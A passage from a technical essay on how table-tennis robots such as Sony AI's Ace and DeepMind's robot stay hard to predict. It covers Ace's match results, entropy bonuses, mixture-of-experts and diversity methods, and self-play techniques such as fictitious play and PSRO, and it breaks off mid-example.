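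Several intermediate players found weaknesses in the robot's play but lacked the strokes to exploit them. Beginners mostly tried simple plans, such as alternating between the robot's forehand and backhand. How exploitable a policy is in practice depends on the opponent's physical skill as well as their understanding of its weaknesses.

The robot also showed some signs of predictability. The coach, who refereed the games, named less predictable placement of certain balls as one of the three most important improvements to make, along with reading spin and strengthening the backhand. The coach is an expert and watched the robot play many opponents, but nobody measured how many points the robot lost because its placement was predictable.

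### A robot that can wait and see

Sony AI's Ace is much faster. It has eight joints, nine cameras that locate the ball and three more camera systems that measure its spin. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), Ace takes about 20 milliseconds from sensing to action, compared with about 230 for elite human players.

Predicting the opponent's next shot helps a human player more than it helps the robot Ace, so Ace gains more from hiding its shots. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that Ace can return the ball at up to 19.6 metres a second. At that speed, a ball would travel the length of the table in 0.14 seconds. Air resistance slows the ball, and a player can gain time by standing further back, but against the fastest shots a person has to start moving before they can react to what they see, while Ace has far less need to guess.

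Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, said the aim was for Ace to win through decisions and tactics, not merely by hitting the ball faster than any person could (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*). John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told O'Brien that Ace's camera system made it hard for a person with two eyes to stand a chance. If Billingsley is right, Ace's wins could be due much more to its senses than to its choice of shots.

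In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals under official rules. It beat three of the elite players and lost to both professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. This version could draw a new skill from its bank of networks for every return, whereas the DeepMind robot drew one for only some returns.

Ace also handled spin much better than DeepMind's robot. Sony AI (2026) reported that Ace returned over 75 percent of balls with spin of up to about 70 turns a second. The conditions differed, but this suggests that chopping the ball, which worked so well against DeepMind's robot, would not have been enough against Ace. Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who won eight from theirs.

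In December 2025, Ace faced four new opponents. It beat both elite players and one of the two professionals, Mayuka Taira.

### Nine skills and a stock of serves

For the matches from February to April 2026, Sony AI replaced the bank with a single network that takes the desired skill as part of its input. Each of the nine skills pairs an aim (left, middle or right) with a spin setting (backspin, topspin or "free", which presumably leaves the spin to the network). Celik and colleagues' mixture of experts is another way to give one robot several strokes.

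An opponent who only wants to lean the right way needs to predict which of three aims Ace will choose, not which of nine skills. If Ace chose all nine skills equally often, whatever the ball, a guess about the aim would be right one time in three. In its account of the 2026 matches, Sony AI does not give the actual probabilities or say whether they depend on the incoming ball or the opponent's position. The probabilities matter because even a coin toss was slightly exploitable in the aim-and-lean game. Sony AI also does not describe anything like the DeepMind robot's preferences, which changed with each opponent.

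Serving is the easiest part of the game to vary, because the server doesn't have to deal with an incoming ball. In 2025, Sony AI used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, to search for serves with high speed and spin. The 2026 search worked differently:

1. A statistical model learned from simulated serves what makes a serve competitive.
2. An evolutionary search proposed new serves, giving priority to those that the model rated highly and that differed most from the serves already tried.
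3. The results of those serves improved the model, and the search continued.
4. The team tried the best serves on the real robot and discarded any that failed.

In 2025, many serves failed at the last step because the simulation did not account for variation in the robot's toss. The new simulation varied the toss, so its serves worked despite small differences, and the team discarded far fewer of them. The team then mirrored every serve so that Ace could use it from either side of the table.

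Searching for novelty gives the robot a reason to keep a serve just because it is different, whereas reward alone does not. But having many serves makes the robot less predictable only if it also varies which one it uses. If it has fifty serves but always opens with the same one, an opponent can still predict the serve on the first point.

### The 2026 results

The robot played 24 best-of-three matches against eight professionals, one of whom, Shiomi, came back for a second session. Ace won 17 of the matches and, by the published scores, 59 percent of the points:

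| Opponent | Date in 2026 | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | Points won by Ace (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 17 February | 195 (women) | 3 of 3 | 62 |
| Shiomi | 26 February | 32 (women) | 3 of 4 | 59 |
| Ono | 4 March | 296 (men) | 0 of 3 | 37 |
| Shiomi, second session | 18 March | 32 (women) | 2 of 2 | 66 |
| Okano | 18 March | 179 (men) | 2 of 2 | 77 |
| Kihara | 25 March | 13 (women) | 3 of 3 | 68 |
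| Ryuzaki | 25 March | 99 (men) | 1 of 3 | 55 |
| Igarashi | 25 March | 211 (men) | 1 of 2 | 52 |
| Hirano | 21 April | 5 (women) | 2 of 2 | 70 |

The rankings are career bests, and some of the players no longer had a ranking by April. The 14 matches against Nagao, Shiomi, Ono and Okano were internal tests without outside umpires. Ace won seven of the ten matches with outside umpires.

Ace beat every opponent except Ono, who won all six of their games. Ace's share of the points fell from 42 percent in the first match to 35 in the second and 33 in the third. Ono's best ranking was the lowest among the four men, yet Okano, whose best was more than a hundred places higher, won only 13 of 57 points against Ace. Ono may have had a kind of shot that Ace handled badly, noticed a habit in its play, or had a good day. Sony AI has not explained the result, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell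 which explanation is right.

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and 4 of 10 against men. Miu Hirano, who had the best career ranking of the players it faced, thought it could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th among men, because men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. She also said it made no mistakes in steady rallies. Her remarks suggest that consistency and power affected the results more than how well either side predicted the other.

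### What players could and could not read

Rui Takenaka, who gave the most specific report of a pattern in Ace's play, said that Ace returned a spinning serve with spin and a plain "knuckle" serve with a plain ball. In comments reported by Will Dunham of Reuters, Takenaka called this the key reason for winning.

The explanation may be physical. When a ball arrives with heavy spin, a player can send some of that spin back, but on a plain ball the racket has to supply all of it. Ace was worse at producing spin than the best people, and even after the upgrades for 2026 it could not match the highest spins that professionals produced. If this was the cause, sampling a different kind of spin would have helped only a little, because the robot's topspin and backspin returns of a plain serve would both have been fairly weak. More powerful motors might have helped more. Sony AI fitted some after Takenaka's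 matches in 2025 but has not reported whether the knuckle serve still worked against the newer robot.

Taira and Hirano, by contrast, both found Ace hard to predict. They attributed this to what they could not see in the robot, and neither mentioned the variety of its shots.

Taira said that because Ace showed no visible reaction, it was impossible to sense which shots it disliked or struggled with. This makes a robot's weaknesses hard to find more than it makes its shots hard to predict. The difficulty should lessen with time, since a player can count which balls the robot misses.

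Hirano missed the psychological side of playing a person. Against a person, she might serve to one spot, expect the opponent to wait there next time, and serve long instead. She also felt that she could press a discouraged opponent, whereas Ace just "resets" after a mistake. A robot whose policy doesn't adapt to earlier serves can't be misled by them, but if she found a serve that worked, she could keep using it. Repetition may therefore work better against such a robot than her usual approach.

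Hirano remarked that Ace stops before it hits, which hides where the ball will go. This behaviour probably comes from the robot's training. In 2026, Sony AI added a reward for getting into position early. The reward was larger when the arm was well placed to hit, when more time passed between the bounce and the hit, and when the robot's base moved less during that time. A robot trained with this reward will move mostly before the ball bounces, much as Hirano described. Sony AI added the reward to cope with faster shots, so it may not have intended to affect how well opponents could read the robot.

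Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Dunham that Ace also surprises people because it learned in simulation instead of by watching human players, so it reacts differently from them. A player who learned to anticipate shots over years of facing people may misread such a robot at first. This unfamiliarity differs from randomness because it wears off with practice, even if the robot's choices stay as varied as before.

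Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would be better to move back from the table. Dürr said in an interview with Sony AI that the team had not intended this habit and did not particularly like it, and that it might narrow the range of shots Ace plays. Training for reward seems to have produced one timing for many different balls, and randomly sampling an aim and a spin would not change that timing. Opponents may find the early hit awkward at first, but with regular play they could learn to be ready sooner.

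Dürr also said that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, and that the team was still working on this. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that most of the learning so far had gone into the strokes, and that tactics within a rally and strategy over a match could still improve.

### How much the variety was worth

Ace's results improved a great deal between April 2025 and April 2026, but the switch to nine sampled skills was only one of many changes. The policy network had about twice as many weights as before, and the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, had about eight times as many. The training shots came from stronger opponents, and the simulation modelled the ball's flight and bounce more accurately. The robot was over four kilograms lighter, had stronger motors in two joints, and detected the ball in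 8.5 milliseconds instead of about 10.

Each of these could win points without making the robot any harder to predict. Some could also change how useful a prediction is. A faster shot with more spin leaves the opponent less time to use what they know, and may beat them even if they guess correctly. The early-positioning reward could have hidden cues that the 2025 robot gave away. The effect of sampling is also unclear, because the 2025 robot already sampled its skills, though from several networks instead of one. Comparing the two years therefore means comparing two ways of producing variety, as there was no version of Ace that always played its favourite shot.

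If sampling raised Ace's share of points by five percentage points, such a comparison would need roughly 1,500 points with sampling and 1,500 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. This assumes that each point is independent. All 24 matches in 2026 came to 892 points. A difference of ten percentage points would need about 390 points in each condition, which a series of that size could provide. The players would also need enough practice to learn the robot's habits. Otherwise, the test might find no benefit simply because the players had not noticed those habits.

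The last matches in Sony AI's June account are the two against Hirano on 21 April. In August, a humanoid robot called Expedition A3 exchanged fast rallies with the Olympic champion Ding Ning in Beijing as part of an opening-ceremony showcase (Global Times, *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning*, 2026). Because this was a showcase, it offers little evidence about how well a champion could exploit a robot's habits.

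### Players with more practice

All eight professionals first played Ace in 2026. If its patterns of play were easy to learn, they might have improved from one match to the next within a session. The scores give mixed evidence of this, assuming Sony AI lists them in the order of play.

Ryuzaki improved most, winning 5 of 27 points in his first match, 22 of 38 in the second and 27 of 54 in the third, and he won both of the later matches. Kihara lost all three of her matches, but her share of the points rose from 15 to 27 to 44 percent. Across the five sessions with at least three matches, the players won 33 percent of points in the first match, 50 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third.

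In the four sessions that ended after two matches, however, their share fell from 42 to 28 percent. Over all nine sessions, it rose only from 38 percent in the first match to 42 percent in the second, which could easily be chance. Where players did improve, they may have been learning Ace's habits, or just getting used to its speed and to facing a robot. We could distinguish these explanations only with a record of where players moved before each shot.

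Shiomi's return is the closest thing to a test of whether longer experience helps. She won one of four matches in February, then lost both when she came back 20 days later. Ace's share of the points rose from 59 to 66 percent, a difference well within chance. Sony AI says it used a single policy network for all the 2026 matches, so Ace's learned strokes were probably the same on both days, though other parts of the system may have changed. A professional with four matches' experience of the robot therefore did no better against it, but it is not known whether she had prepared for it in between.

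Other players have faced Ace more often. Yamato Kawamata, a coach, has played against it since late 2023, and Miyu Sasaki has returned for several matches since April 2025. Akito Saeki played in both the April and December 2025 tournaments, and Takenaka had also faced Ace before playing in December. Sony AI's summary of the December results covers four new opponents and seems to leave out Saeki and Takenaka. A series of scores for any of these returning players would be better evidence of whether people can learn to beat Ace than a win over another newcomer.

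Sony AI trains new versions of its robot, Ace, on shots from earlier matches, so any comparison across matches would have to account for the robot's own progress. Guilherme Maeda, who works on Ace's serves and evaluation, said that the team always learned something from a new opponent, who might reveal flaws that nobody had seen before. D'Ambrosio and colleagues improved their robot similarly, through seven rounds of play and retraining against more than 50 people. A habit that a regular opponent notices in one version may therefore be gone in the next.

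The players' comments are consistent with the idea that experience helps. Taira and Hirano were playing Ace for the first time and found it hard to predict. Takenaka had faced it before and knew which serve would bring an easy ball.

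## Learning several ways to play the same ball

The Google DeepMind and Sony AI robots had several skills because their designers specified them. Designers can also change the training so that an agent finds several strokes itself and keeps them. This requires an objective that rewards having a second stroke for the same ball and a policy that can represent both.

### Paying for variety

The usual reward for variety is an entropy bonus. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, trained policies to maximise

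$$J(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_t+\alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation, and $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice in that situation. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Entropy here uses natural logarithms, so an even choice between two strokes has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, instead of 1 bit.

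Take again the forehand that wins 0.60 of points and the backhand that wins 0.58. If the robot plays the forehand with probability $p$, the objective is

$$0.58+0.02p-\alpha\big[p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

Its slope is zero when $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.02}{\alpha}$, which gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.02/\alpha}}.$$

| Weight $\alpha$ | Forehands (percent) | Points won (percent) |
|---|---|---|
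| 0 | 100 | 60.0 |
| 0.005 | 98 | 60.0 |
| 0.02 | 73 | 59.5 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 59.1 |

With the bonus, the forehand's lead in the softmax policy stops growing at $0.02/\alpha$ instead of growing forever. If the two strokes are exactly tied, any positive weight on the bonus makes an even split the best policy, so learning now pulls the policy back towards that split whenever chance moves it towards one stroke.

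With more actions and longer games, the best policy plays each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ includes all later rewards and entropy bonuses, so the agent also gains by steering towards situations where it will have several good options.

The bonus also rewards using bad strokes. Suppose the robot also has ten poor strokes that each win 30 percent of points. At a weight of 0.02 it practically never uses them, but at 0.1 they make up 21 percent of its shots and the share of points it wins falls to 53 percent. The formula also doesn't account for how an opponent could exploit the resulting frequencies, so a policy that plays 73 percent forehands may be far from an equilibrium.

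### Jitter around one stroke

An entropy bonus can also make one stroke sloppier instead of producing a second one. In the earlier racket example, a forehand needed a setting near $+1$ and a backhand a setting near $-1$. A bell curve centred on $+1$ with a width (standard deviation) of 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.89. Doubling its width adds $\ln 2$ to its entropy. Keeping it narrow and adding an equally likely second peak at $-1$ also adds $\ln 2$, so both changes raise the bonus equally.

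However, the wide forehand earns a reward of 0.71, while the two narrow strokes still earn 0.89. A policy that can have two peaks therefore does better by learning the backhand, but a Gaussian policy has only one peak and can earn the bonus only by widening it. Its opponent would see only forehands, some of them badly hit. Widening the peak to cover both strokes would reduce the reward far more, a problem that *Flow-based Policy With Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also describes.

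Adding noise to a more flexible policy may not help either. In *PolicyFlow*'s six-goal test, the policy still went to only a few goals when the researchers added uniform noise to its actions. A bonus for Gaussian entropy helped somewhat.

Haarnoja and colleagues trained a second network to turn random numbers into actions, so the action distribution can take almost any shape rather than being limited to a bell curve's single peak. Another solution is to combine several bell curves.

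### A mixture of experts

Celik and colleagues used several bell curves in their 2021 method, SVSL. In 2024, Celik and colleagues replaced its simpler parts with neural networks and called the new method Di-SkilL. Both train a mixture of experts, a policy made up of several smaller policies and a rule for choosing among them. The symbols have these meanings in table tennis:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
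| $c$ | The context: where the incoming ball lands and where the robot should send it |
| $\theta$ | The numbers that define a whole swing |
| $o$ | One of the experts |
| $\pi(\theta\mid c,o)$ | Expert $o$'s bell curve over swings for context $c$ |
| $\pi(o\mid c)$ | The probability of choosing expert $o$ for context $c$ |
| $\pi(c\mid o)$ | How often expert $o$ practises on context $c$ |

In Di-SkilL's basic table tennis task, $c$ has four numbers and $\theta$ has 23. Of these 23, 21 shape the paths of the arm's seven joints, one sets when the swing starts and one sets how long it lasts. When a ball arrives, the robot draws an expert according to $\pi(o\mid c)$, takes a swing from that expert's bell curve and carries it out. The complete policy is

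$$\pi(\theta\mid c)=\sum_o \pi(o\mid c)\,\pi(\theta\mid c,o).$$

Each expert has a single peak, but the mixture can have as many peaks as there are experts.

Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(c)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\theta\mid c)}[R(c,\theta)]+\alpha H(\pi(\theta\mid c))\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(c)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

$R(c,\theta)$ is the reward for the whole swing, $p(c)$ is the distribution of contexts that the robot will face, and $\pi(c)$ is the distribution of contexts that the experts collectively practise on. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Its weight $\beta$ controls how closely practice must match the real task.

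The entropy in this formula belongs to the whole mixture, so it depends on every expert at once. Bayes' rule splits it up:

$$-\ln\pi(\theta\mid c)=-\ln\pi(\theta\mid c,o)-\ln\pi(o\mid c)+\ln\pi(o\mid c,\theta).$$

The last term contains the probability that swing $\theta$, played in context $c$, came from expert $o$. Celik and colleagues calculate this probability from the previous version of the policy, written $\tilde\pi(o\mid c,\theta)$, and hold it fixed during an update. Each expert can then learn separately by maximising

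$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(c,\theta)+\alpha\ln\tilde\pi(o\mid c,\theta)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi(\theta\mid c,o))\big],$$

where the averages run over the contexts on which the expert practises and the swings it tries.

The term $\alpha\ln\tilde\pi(o\mid c,\theta)$ penalises experts for making the same swings. It is zero when a swing could have come only from expert $o$, and negative when another expert might have produced it. Suppose two experts are equally likely to play a ball and both use the forehand. Then $\tilde\pi$ is one half, and at $\alpha=0.1$ each expert's score falls from 0.60 to 0.53. An expert that switched to a backhand nobody else used would score 0.58, so learning favours the switch. At $\alpha=0.02$, the shared forehand scores 0.586, which is higher than the backhand's 0.58, so an expert that can hold only one stroke would keep the forehand.

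The 2021 team tested this mechanism on a simulated ten-segment arm that had to reach points while avoiding obstacles. With 60 experts, SVSL found several postures for the same point. When the researchers removed the terms that push experts apart, the experts settled on nearly the same posture, some passed through obstacles, and parts of the target area had no trained expert.

In table tennis, the term that pushes experts apart had a weight of only 0.00001 in SVSL and 0.001 in Di-SkilL, while the reward for one swing could reach about 7. A Di-SkilL expert identical to nine others would lose only 0.002. The term can therefore separate experts only when their alternatives are almost equally good. That suits a competitor, who has little use for a much weaker stroke, but it also suggests that some of the variety came from the experts' random starting points and the different balls they practised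 on.

### Choosing which balls to practise on

An expert that has to learn every ball may end up with a compromise that suits none of them. SVSL and Di-SkilL therefore let each expert concentrate on the contexts where it does well. In Di-SkilL, a small network gives every context a score $\phi_o(c)$, and

$$\pi(c\mid o)=\frac{e^{\phi_o(c)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A round of training in the basic table tennis task goes as follows:

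1. The program resets the simulation many times to obtain 5,000 possible contexts.
2. Each expert draws 50 of them according to $\pi(c\mid o)$.
3. The expert tries one swing in each context, and the simulator returns a reward.
4. The program updates the expert and its scores, with limits on how far each can change in one round.

The scores change so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(c\mid o)}\big[L(o,c)+(\beta-\alpha)\ln\tilde\pi(o\mid c)\big]+\beta H(\pi(c\mid o)).$$

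Here $L(o,c)$ is the value of the expert's own objective in context $c$, and $\tilde\pi(o\mid c)$, the probability that expert $o$ handles that context, again comes from the previous policy. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the middle term moves the expert away from balls that others already cover. The entropy term counteracts this by spreading the expert's practice over a wider range of balls, so that the experts' ranges overlap. The robot has two ways to play the same ball only where those ranges overlap.

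The same scores determine which expert plays. All experts have equal weight overall, so

$$\pi(o\mid c)=\frac{\pi(c\mid o)}{\sum_{o'}\pi(c\mid o')}.$$

If only a forehand expert and a backhand expert practise on a certain ball, and the forehand expert does so three times as often, the robot plays that ball with a forehand 75 percent of the time. These frequencies therefore result from training, and nobody chooses them with an opponent in mind.

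With five experts, a version of Di-SkilL that did not let experts choose their practice had a much lower success rate in table tennis than the full method. Another version without this choice practised on 260 balls per expert in each round instead of 50, and needed more practice overall to reach the full method's level.

### What the table tennis tests measured

Celik and colleagues ran three table tennis comparisons in simulation. They compared SVSL with HiREPS and LaDiPS, which also learn mixtures. They compared Di-SkilL mainly with BBRL, and this comparison is more useful because BBRL learns only a single bell curve over swings for each context.

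| Method and task | Experts | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVSL, fixed ball speed | 50 | 20 | Higher reward than HiREPS and LaDiPS |
| Di-SkilL, basic task | 5 | At least 4 | High success, but BBRL slightly better |
| Di-SkilL, varying ball speed | 10 | 24 | BBRL learned faster, Di-SkilL slightly better in the end |

For Di-SkilL and BBRL, a return was successful if the ball landed on the opponent's side within 20 centimetres of the target. The 2024 team also ran SVSL with 20 experts on the basic task, where it reached about 80 percent. Learning several strokes evidently made little difference to Di-SkilL's accuracy. The benefit was clearer when the robot had to push a box around an obstacle. That task has several distinct routes, and Di-SkilL did better on it than BBRL.

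The 2021 team also measured variety by drawing 1,000 swings from the mixture for each of 1,600 contexts and calculating their average entropy. SVSL had the highest average of the three methods. For one fixed ball and target, its robot could play two different forehands, one of them like a smash, and a backhand. The 2024 team showed forehands and backhands from a single Di-SkilL policy, but the incoming ball's speed and landing point varied between the examples. These strokes show that the robot had learned both techniques, but not that it would use both on the same ball.

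None of these tests had an opponent, so they did not measure whether varied strokes win points by being harder to predict. The target is part of the context, so every expert aims for the same spot. An opponent who knew how the robot picked its targets could move there whichever stroke was coming. Different strokes might still help by changing the ball's speed or spin, or by making the robot's movements harder to read, but the robot would also have to vary the target to hide the ball's direction.

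Dong and colleagues' humanoid varies where it aims but uses one controller for every swing. In simulation, 94.3 percent of its legal returns landed within 30 centimetres of the chosen spot. It won three real-world games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. If those scores are in order of play, the player did better each time. The player may have learned the robot's habits or just got used to it, but three games are too few to tell.

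### One network with a label

Instead of training separate experts, a designer can give one network an extra input, a label that selects the way of playing. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, did this with a method called SMERL. The agent draws a label $z$ at random and keeps it for a whole episode. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the label from the situations the agent reaches. The reward at each step is

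$$r+\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[R\ge R^*-\varepsilon]\,\big(\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)\big),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $R$ is the total task reward for the episode and $R^*$ is the best total that an ordinary agent achieved. The discriminator gives the correct label the probability $q(z\mid s)$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it. With five equally likely labels, the bracket on the right is zero if the discriminator is only guessing and about 1.6 if it is certain.

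The factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and zero otherwise, so the agent gets no extra reward for playing badly in a distinctive way. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.05 in the stroke example, the backhand would qualify and the strokes that win 0.30 would not. This comes close to meeting the requirement in the argument for variety that the alternatives be nearly as good as the favourite.

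Kumar and colleagues wanted the alternatives so that an agent could cope with changed conditions. After training, they tested simulated robots with, for example, an obstacle in the way or some motors broken. The agent tried each label once and kept the one that worked best. A competitor would instead have to draw a new label often, perhaps for every ball, which SMERL does not train an agent to do. Ace's nine skills are also labels, but Sony AI decided in advance what each one meant.

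*Diversifying AI* (2023) applied a similar idea to the chess program AlphaZero. One network represented a team of players with different styles and favourite openings, and the system chose the most promising of their ideas. The team was 50 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 57 percent against it. So variety can strengthen play even in a game where a perfect player has no need to be unpredictable.

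### Searching for a collection

Quality-diversity search is meant to find a large collection of good solutions that differ from one another. In MAP-Elites, a well-known version, the designer chooses some features of behaviour, which for table tennis could be the speed of the return and the side on which it lands. The program divides the possible values of these features into cells, alters existing solutions at random, and keeps the best one found in each cell. It keeps the best slow shot to the left even if a fast shot to the right wins more points, because it only compares solutions in the same cell.

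Robotics researchers have used such collections as repertoires of movements and as a way to cope with damage, according to *Learning Hierarchical Skill Policies with Offline Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Choosing the features helps in competition because the designer can pick the ones that matter to an opponent, but it is also extra work. *AutoQD* (2025) tries to remove that work by finding the features automatically. Celik and colleagues point out that these methods also do not easily handle tasks in which every new ball needs a different swing.

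Most methods of this kind rely on random changes, which become impractical for large networks. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, to train a small set of policies together with a reward that depends on the whole set. In tasks with only image input, these policies performed about as well as ordinary PPO and were much more diverse.

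### Policies with many peaks

Diffusion policies, which build actions from random noise, can represent several strokes without separate experts or labels. Their entropy is hard to calculate, which makes an entropy bonus difficult to apply. *DIME* (Celik, Li and colleagues, 2025) solved this by maximising a lower bound on the entropy. It beat other diffusion methods on all 13 simulated control tasks and leading Gaussian methods on ten. The tasks had no opponent, and the scores measured reward rather than how many ways of acting DIME kept.

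Diffusion policies can also collapse when they learn from examples instead of reward. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block through 180 degrees. Every batch of examples contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise solutions, but each of the ten training runs still collapsed onto one direction, which differed between runs. On average, a policy used its more common direction in 97.6 percent of trials.

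Zhang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the usual practice of pairing training examples with noise at random. Similar noisy inputs can then lead to opposite actions, so the network learns something close to their average, and small chance effects in training push it towards one solution. They instead match each action in a batch with nearby noise, so that different regions of noise correspond to different solutions. In three simulated tasks with two solutions, this increased the share of the rarer solution by a factor of 6 to 14.6. In two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the split was even.

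### Measuring variety

Comparing these methods requires a measure of how varied an agent's behaviour is, and the simplest measures can mislead. Two networks with very different weights may act in the same way, so *System Neural Diversity* (2023) measures differences in what policies do. Entropy can rise as much from a sloppy forehand as from a new backhand, as the racket example showed.

Methods that use labels often measure how easily a discriminator can recover the label from the behaviour. This objective can conflict with maximising entropy. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that entropy is at its maximum when every label leads to completely random actions, but the label then has no effect. A discriminator can also rely on trivial differences. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) gives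 the example of a four-legged robot that lifts one foot 9 centimetres under one label and 10 under another. The discriminator can separate the two gaits perfectly, but they would look the same to a person watching. Adding noise to the discriminator's input makes such small differences less useful.

In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) found similar problems with diversity measures that compare actions. In simulated football, a team could score highly by having an idle player far from the ball move at random. They also compared three routes across a five-by-five grid, two of which zigzagged close to the diagonal while the third followed the edge. One action-based measure put the two diagonal routes further apart (0.5) than a diagonal route and the edge route (0.125). A measure based on the distance between the squares visited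 put the two diagonal routes closer together (5.7) than a diagonal route and the edge route (11.3), as a person would.

A distance measure helps only if it compares the right things. A robot arm with seven joints can often bring the racket to the same position with its elbow high or low. A measure based on the arm's posture would count these as different, though the ball might leave the racket in the same way. SVSL's reported entropy has this weakness because it measures variation in the swings rather than in the resulting shots.

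Suppose one robot has ten equally likely swings that all send the ball left, and another has one style of swing that it aims left or right with equal probability. The first robot has 3.3 bits of entropy in its choice of swing but none in the ball's direction, so an opponent can always lean left. The second has only 1 bit of entropy, but all of it is in the ball's direction.

A measure of diversity meant for competition should therefore compare what the ball does after each stroke the robot might play to the same incoming ball, including its direction, depth, speed and spin. D'Ambrosio and colleagues measured where each skill's shots landed, which comes closer to this than the entropy of joint movements does.

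## Training against populations to find a mixed strategy

A robot that has learned several good strokes still has to learn how often to play each one. It cannot learn this from an opponent with fixed habits, because one choice is usually best every time. Self-play provides an opponent that changes as the robot does, but training can cycle through the same strategies. Several training methods try to prevent this by keeping a population of different opponents and looking for a mixed strategy that performs well against all of them.

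### Going round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, if the first agent always plays rock, a new agent trained to beat it learns to play paper. The next one learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock. Each agent wins every game against its predecessor, so a graph of these results would look like steady progress, even though the fourth agent is the same as the first.

Learning in small steps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent plays the three moves with probabilities $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$ and practises against an exact copy of itself. The expected scores of the moves are

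$$q_R=p_S-p_P,\qquad q_P=p_R-p_S,\qquad q_S=p_P-p_R.$$

Let each probability grow or shrink at a rate set by its move's score, so that $\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,q_i$. The three scores add up to zero, which gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(p_R\,p_P\,p_S)=q_R+q_P+q_S=0.$$

The product of the three probabilities therefore never changes. An agent that starts by playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has a product of 1/32. At the equilibrium, where each move has a probability of one third, the product is 1/27, so the agent never reaches it and circles it instead. If the agent learns in separate steps, multiplying each probability by $e^{\eta q_i}$ and rescaling, the product shrinks at every step and the agent drifts outwards, towards strategies that play a single move. Rudolph and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods in self-play generally cycle, diverge or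 behave chaotically in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves.

Table tennis is less circular than this. A policy that learns a more accurate shot can beat every earlier version of itself, so self-play can make progress. Self-play is more likely to circle among shots of similar strength, where the best choice depends on what the opponent expects.

### Answering the average

The circling agent is never at the equilibrium, but over one full circle it plays each move exactly a third of the time. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, uses such averages by training each new strategy against the average of all the earlier ones instead of only the latest.

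In rock-paper-scissors, the first strategy is again rock and the second is paper. The third is also paper, because paper still does best against an even mix of rock and paper. If the learner settles ties by choosing a move it has not just played, the counts develop like this:

| Strategies so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | A best response wins, per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
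| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.08 |

Each new strategy is still a single move that an opponent could beat every time, but the average of the strategies improves. After 100 strategies, a best response to the average wins only 0.01 per game. To play the average, the agent picks one of its past strategies at random before each game and uses it for the whole game.

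In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of this average tends to zero, but it can take a long time. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play with exact best responses on hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. After 512 rounds, exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of the four games. A form of counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts the choice in each situation according to how much better the alternatives would have done, reduced it to about 0.001 or less in the same number of rounds. These calculations store a separate entry for every situation in the game, which is impossible for a robot. With neural networks, each round of fictitious play requires a complete run of reinforcement learning, so 512 rounds would take a great deal of computation.

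### Policy-space response oracles

Giving every past strategy equal weight wastes effort on ones that no sensible opponent would use. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that calculates the weights instead. They called it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Each player has a population of policies, and training repeats four steps:

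1. The program plays every policy in one population against every policy in the other and records the average results in a payoff table.
2. It treats the table as a small game, in which each player's only choice is which policy to use, and finds the equilibrium mix.
3. For each player, it trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against an opponent who draws a policy from that mix before each game.
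4. It adds the new policies to the populations and starts again, until no new policy does better than the existing ones.

The aiming game from earlier, in which the robot does best by aiming left 37.5 percent of the time, shows how this works. Suppose each side starts with one policy, aiming left for the robot and leaning left for the opponent:

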